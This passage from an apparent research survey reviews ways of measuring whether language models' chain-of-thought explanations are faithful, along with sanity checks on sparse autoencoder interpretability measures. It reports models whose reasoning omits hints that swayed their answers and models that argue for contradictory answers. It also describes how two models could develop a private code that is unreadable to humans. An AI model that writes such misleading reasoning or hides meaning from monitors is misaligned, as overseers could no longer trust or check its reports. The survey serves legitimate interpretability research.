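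These rates are hard to compare, partly because they depend on how the evaluator decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, left hint tests out of their experiments for this reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a language model as the judge and checked its answers against their own labels. The answers matched the labels for 80% of texts, but few texts mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would also have matched most of the labels. Only 36% of the texts that the judge marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and the judge found only 31% of the texts that mentioned it.

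Together, these figures imply that the judge marked about 14% of the texts as mentioning the hint, while about 16% actually did. The overall rate was therefore nearly right, although the judge was usually wrong about which texts mentioned the hint. Deciding whether to trust a particular text requires a much better judge.

An evaluator can also look for the hint's influence inside the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model that read the whole text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the language model. The internal activity therefore contained information about the hint that the language model couldn't get from the text.

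Planted hints are artificial, so poor results on them might not carry over to ordinary questions. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. A single contradiction shows only that one answer is wrong, since a model could faithfully report a bad argument. But if a model keeps answering "yes" to both versions of such questions, it is probably influenced by a tendency to say "yes" that its arguments don't mention.

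### Counting mentions or measuring the change

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Pepa Atanasova and others changed a model's answer by inserting words into its input. An explanation failed the test if it contained none of those words. The researchers acknowledge that the inserted words may have changed the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of the input. An explanation that named only that part would fail, although it might be accurate.

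The test also ignores how much the probabilities change. Siegel and others point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that a rise from 49% to 51% can count as a change of answer, while a rise from 1% to 49% doesn't, although it is far larger. Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, measures the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. They define the size as the total variation distance:

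distance = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|, summed over the possible answers

When there are only two possible answers, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. Suppose an evaluator inserts a word into four different questions, and two models, A and B, respond with identical probabilities but write different explanations:

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Distance | Answer changes? | Does A mention the word? | Does B mention the word? |
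|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% → 51% | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 48% → 52% | 0.04 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1% → 49% | 0.48 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 5% → 45% | 0.40 | No | No | Yes |

The yes-or-no test counts only the first two questions, so A passes both and B fails both. The correlation is −0.99 for A and 0.99 for B, because B mentions the words that had large effects and A mentions words that had little effect. If faithfulness means reporting what influenced the model, B's explanations are better.

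Measuring the correlation also exposes a trick that works on the yes-or-no test. A model that copied the whole question into every explanation would always pass that test, because it would always mention the inserted word, but its mentions wouldn't correlate with the size of the effect. However, a correlation needs many questions, so it can't show whether a single explanation is faithful.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

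An evaluator can also leave the prompt alone and disturb the reasoning text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

- Early answering: cut the text short and ask for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes: put a mistake in one step and let the model write the rest.
- Filler tokens: replace the whole text with dots.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning and let the model write the rest.

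The answer should stay the same after paraphrasing and change after the other three.

Later researchers have applied the same idea to single steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions a 2026 method that corrupts a step and measures how much the model's preference for its answer changes. Corrupting a step stopped having an effect 70% to 85% of the way through the text, so the last steps seem to have had little influence on the answer.

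If the answer stays the same after an evaluator cuts a model's written reasoning short, the model may have ignored the reasoning, but it may also have found everything it needed in the remaining part or finished a short calculation without writing it down. The result also depends on the question's difficulty, because a model that can answer an easy question without reasoning will keep its answer however much of the text is missing. The title of a 2024 reply by Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, summarizes this concern.

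Inserting mistakes produces equally ambiguous results. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The text correctly gives the product of 2 and 3 as 6, wrongly gives their sum as 23, and then states that 6 is greater than 5. The last step uses the correct sum, which appears nowhere earlier in the text. Arcuschin et al. also found models that silently corrected their own errors this way.

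Suppose an evaluator changes the sum in a correct version of this text from 5 to 7 and lets the model continue:

| How the model continues | Answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "6 is less than 7" | Changes to "no" | The model used the written sum |
| "6 is greater than 5" | Stays "yes" | The model used a sum that isn't in the text |
| "The sum should be 5, not 7, and 6 is greater than 5" | Stays "yes" | The model read the text, found the mistake and reported the correction |

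An evaluator who records only the answer would give the last two cases the same bad score, even though the text in the last case shows why the answer stayed the same. The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by reading the new steps. Penalising every unchanged answer would also favour models that can't spot mistakes.

Damaged texts can be off-distribution inputs, like photographs with grey holes. Zaman and Srivastava's version of early answering in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* kept the first third of the characters, which often left a broken sentence. When they shortened the text in ways that left complete sentences, the gap between two models' results narrowed on three of four tasks and widened on the fourth. Some of the original gap therefore came from differences in how the models handled broken sentences.

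### Making a model forget one step

In 2025, Tutek and others introduced a test that changes the model's weights instead of the text. They split a chain of thought into steps. For each step, they train a separate copy of the model to forget what the step states, while limiting other changes to the copy's behaviour. If any copy gives a different answer, the chain of thought passes. The copies answer without writing any reasoning, so the test checks whether the model has stored the knowledge that the text states and relies on it for the answer.

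A text with more steps has more chances to pass. Suppose that forgetting any one step has a 10% chance of changing the answer as a side effect, even when the model didn't rely on that step. A one-step text would then pass wrongly 10% of the time, and an eight-step text would pass wrongly 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of the time if the chances are independent. Sun and colleagues propose scoring a text by the proportion of its steps that change the answer, so one accidental change out of eight gives a score of 0.125 rather than a full pass. This is better for comparing long and short texts, but side effects can still raise the score.

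As Sun and colleagues note, the test also misses information that influenced the reasoning but doesn't appear in the text. For example, if a professor's hint changed the answer but the text gives only scientific facts, the text can still pass if the model also relied on one of those facts.

### Is a missing hint a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava used this difference to challenge the conclusion that chains of thought are mostly unfaithful. They gave three small language models questions with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, the answer hidden in metadata, and black squares that marked an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test. They then ran two other tests on the texts that had failed:

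- When they replaced the text with dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of texts in many settings, and for up to 60% with Llama-3.2-3B.
- When they made Llama-3.2-3B forget single steps, at least half of the texts they could test passed in every setting.

In a smaller follow-up with Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, up to 72% of the texts that had failed the hint test passed the test with dots. Because the judge was poor, some texts may have mentioned the hint after all, which could have affected these comparisons. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated both tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

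However, the two tests are likely to disagree. The forgetting test, which checks whether the reasoning states knowledge the model relied on, covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without its reasoning. The other test replaces the reasoning with dots to check whether the model needed it. This will usually leave the answers to those questions unchanged, so reasoning covered by the forgetting test will usually fail the other one. Reasoning can also pass either test and still leave out the hint.

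#### More attempts

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that many of the failed texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A chain of thought has to compress a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it may leave out a real influence without giving a false one. To test this, they generated 128 texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

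Here n is the number of texts that lead to the hinted answer, c is the number of these that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the result for gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. For the other two kinds of hint, the result hardly rose in any of the small models.

The rise is weak evidence of incompleteness, because almost any rate of mention produces a rise. If 10 texts out of 100 mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%, but a person who reads one text still has only a 10% chance of learning about the hint. Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If no text mentioned the hint but the judge wrongly marked 10 out of 100 as mentioning it, faithful@16 would also be 84%. The flat results for the other hints show that such errors weren't equally common for every hint, but they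 don't rule out errors for the professor's opinion.

#### Direct and indirect effects

Their other argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has directly from the effect it has through the reasoning text. The evaluator combines prompts and texts from different runs and records the probability of the hinted answer. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
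|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.1 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.4 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.5 |

The direct effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the indirect effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. In the three small models, texts that didn't mention the professor's opinion still had a clear indirect effect on every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect for black squares.

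This is good evidence that the models used their texts, but it doesn't show that the texts gave the real reasons for their answers. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a false argument for B, and the argument then makes B more likely. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would learn nothing about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the text is false. But an incomplete text can be as misleading as a false one for someone checking whether a model was influenced by something it shouldn't have used.

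### Faithfulness or self-consistency

In *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations*, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object more broadly that the existing tests evaluate self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings.

Suppose two models calculate 17 × 6 and both write that they added 60 and 42. One did, but the other subtracted 18 from 120. If they respond identically to every change to the prompt or the written reasoning, every test based on outputs gives them the same score, although only one model's explanation is true.

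The objection is convincing for claims about internal steps, but less so for claims about the prompt. If adding a hint changes the answer, the hint mattered, whatever happened inside the model. A claim that the model didn't use the hint is then false, and the evaluator can establish this from the outputs alone. Consistency tests can therefore detect some false explanations.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. This gives a more detailed result than checking for one inserted word. But CC-SHAP also computes its values from the model's outputs, so it can't distinguish the two multiplication models either. Tutek and others address the objection more directly by changing the model's weights, though they also judge the result by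 the model's answers.

### Comparisons with edited models

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* replies to the objection differently, by testing whether the measures can identify explanations already known to be true. Zaman and Srivastava gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. For example, one copy might treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first copy.

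The table shows each measure's diagnosticity, or the share of such pairs it ranked correctly (ties count as half, and guessing would score 0.5). The results are for two models from 2024, on simple facts and on questions that require several steps of reasoning:

| Measure | Simple facts, Qwen 2.5 | Simple facts, Gemma 2 | Several steps, Qwen 2.5 | Several steps, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
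| Early answering | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.542 | 0.402 |

The filler tokens measure did best overall and was the only one clearly better than chance on the multi-step questions. These scores use the change in the model's confidence. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the diagnosticity of filler tokens for simple facts with Qwen fell from 0.828 to 0.500. The drop probably occurred because this yes-or-no version usually gave both explanations the same result. Siegel and others had also argued for using probabilities instead of changes in the answer.

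The success of filler tokens may have little to do with the dots, however. The score is the model's confidence after the real explanation minus its confidence after the dots. If the evaluator replaces each explanation with the same three dots, the second number is the same for both explanations, so the explanation that makes the model more confident gets the higher score. An explanation that agrees with what the model has just learned about Rihanna may well do that. The original version differs only in the number of dots, because it replaces every character with one.

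The way Zaman and Srivastava edited the models also limits the results. In the main experiments, they put the new facts in the prompt and left the weights alone, so a measure could do well by detecting agreement between the prompt and the explanation. This is less of a concern because changing the weights instead made no significant difference on two of the three tasks they repeated. But some edits didn't work. Zaman and Srivastava expected an edited model to predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. This almost always happened for simple facts, but it happened less than half the time for analogies about capital cities, where the edits contradicted well-known facts. The analogy results are therefore weak evidence about the measures.

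#### Training a model to do well on one measure

Sun and colleagues compared measures in 2026 without trying to establish which explanations are true. They generated several chains of thought for each question, picked the best and worst according to one measure, and trained the model to write chains of thought like the best one. They then scored the new chains of thought with other measures. If two measures capture the same property, training that improves the score on one should also improve the score on the other.

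Training on the forgetting test improved the measures that disturb the text in 24 of 30 comparisons on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on another. Training on one of these text-based measures improved another less reliably, in 45 of 72 comparisons on the first set and 51 of 72 on the second, where 36 would be expected by chance. Adding mistakes and paraphrasing conflicted in particular, probably because a model whose answers change easily tends to do well on the mistakes test and badly on the paraphrasing test.

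Sun and colleagues recommend the forgetting test as the more general training target, but the gains were small. On the first set of questions, training directly on the test raised the test score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training also changes the model, so a higher score may mean that the model depends more on what it writes, not that it describes an unchanged calculation better, though either effect might be useful.

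Other recent comparisons also found that the choice of measure matters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness measures to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in later prompts. The measures often disagreed, and explanations chosen with either one could help or harm accuracy, depending on the task and model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that researchers should report such measures together instead of treating them as interchangeable.

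*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared faithfulness measures with human labels for individual texts and found that the measures fail to detect unfaithful reasoning when models give wrong answers. This is a serious weakness because people are especially likely to examine the reasoning when an answer is wrong. However, the human labels may partly measure plausibility.

### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

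Some researchers try to explain a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild this activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about law". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature is active. The more accurate the predictions, the more interpretable the feature is supposed to be.

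Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind weight randomisation to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of model had similar interpretability scores. The gap between them narrowed as the models got bigger.

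The descriptions may still be true. A random network receives the same numbers each time a word such as "file" appears, so a feature that is active only for "file" can exist without any training, and the description "the word file" would be correct. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation with a control in which each appearance of a word had new random numbers, and the scores fell nearly to the level of guessing.

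Trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Entropy measures this spread. It is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word and 1.39 for one that responds equally to four. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few words. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference because a simple feature can be as easy to describe as an abstract one.

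Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from training, not that they have learned nothing. A reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic scoring procedure.

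Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Score (higher is better) | Partly random autoencoder | Normal autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
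| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. Its features had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, which allows up to 36% of a feature's squared length to come from training. Its good scores are therefore weaker evidence against the measures than those of the versions with completely fixed parts.

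Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activity from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real models may be organised differently from this artificial data, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activity well without finding most of the features that produced it.

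*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection for evaluating sparse autoencoders. Chanin repeated measurements with different random seeds, compared scores with known features in artificial data, and checked whether the scores distinguished autoencoders at different stages of training. Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

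Rebuilding internal activity is also a poor test of explanations written in words. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe internal activity and another to rebuild the activity from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the two models could develop a private code, in which ordinary words stand for unrelated patterns of activity. The second model could then rebuild the activity perfectly from text that means nothing to a human reader. The paper proposes judging a description by how many correct predictions it supports about what the model being explained would do under changed conditions. The score would depend on that model's behaviour, which the description can't influence.
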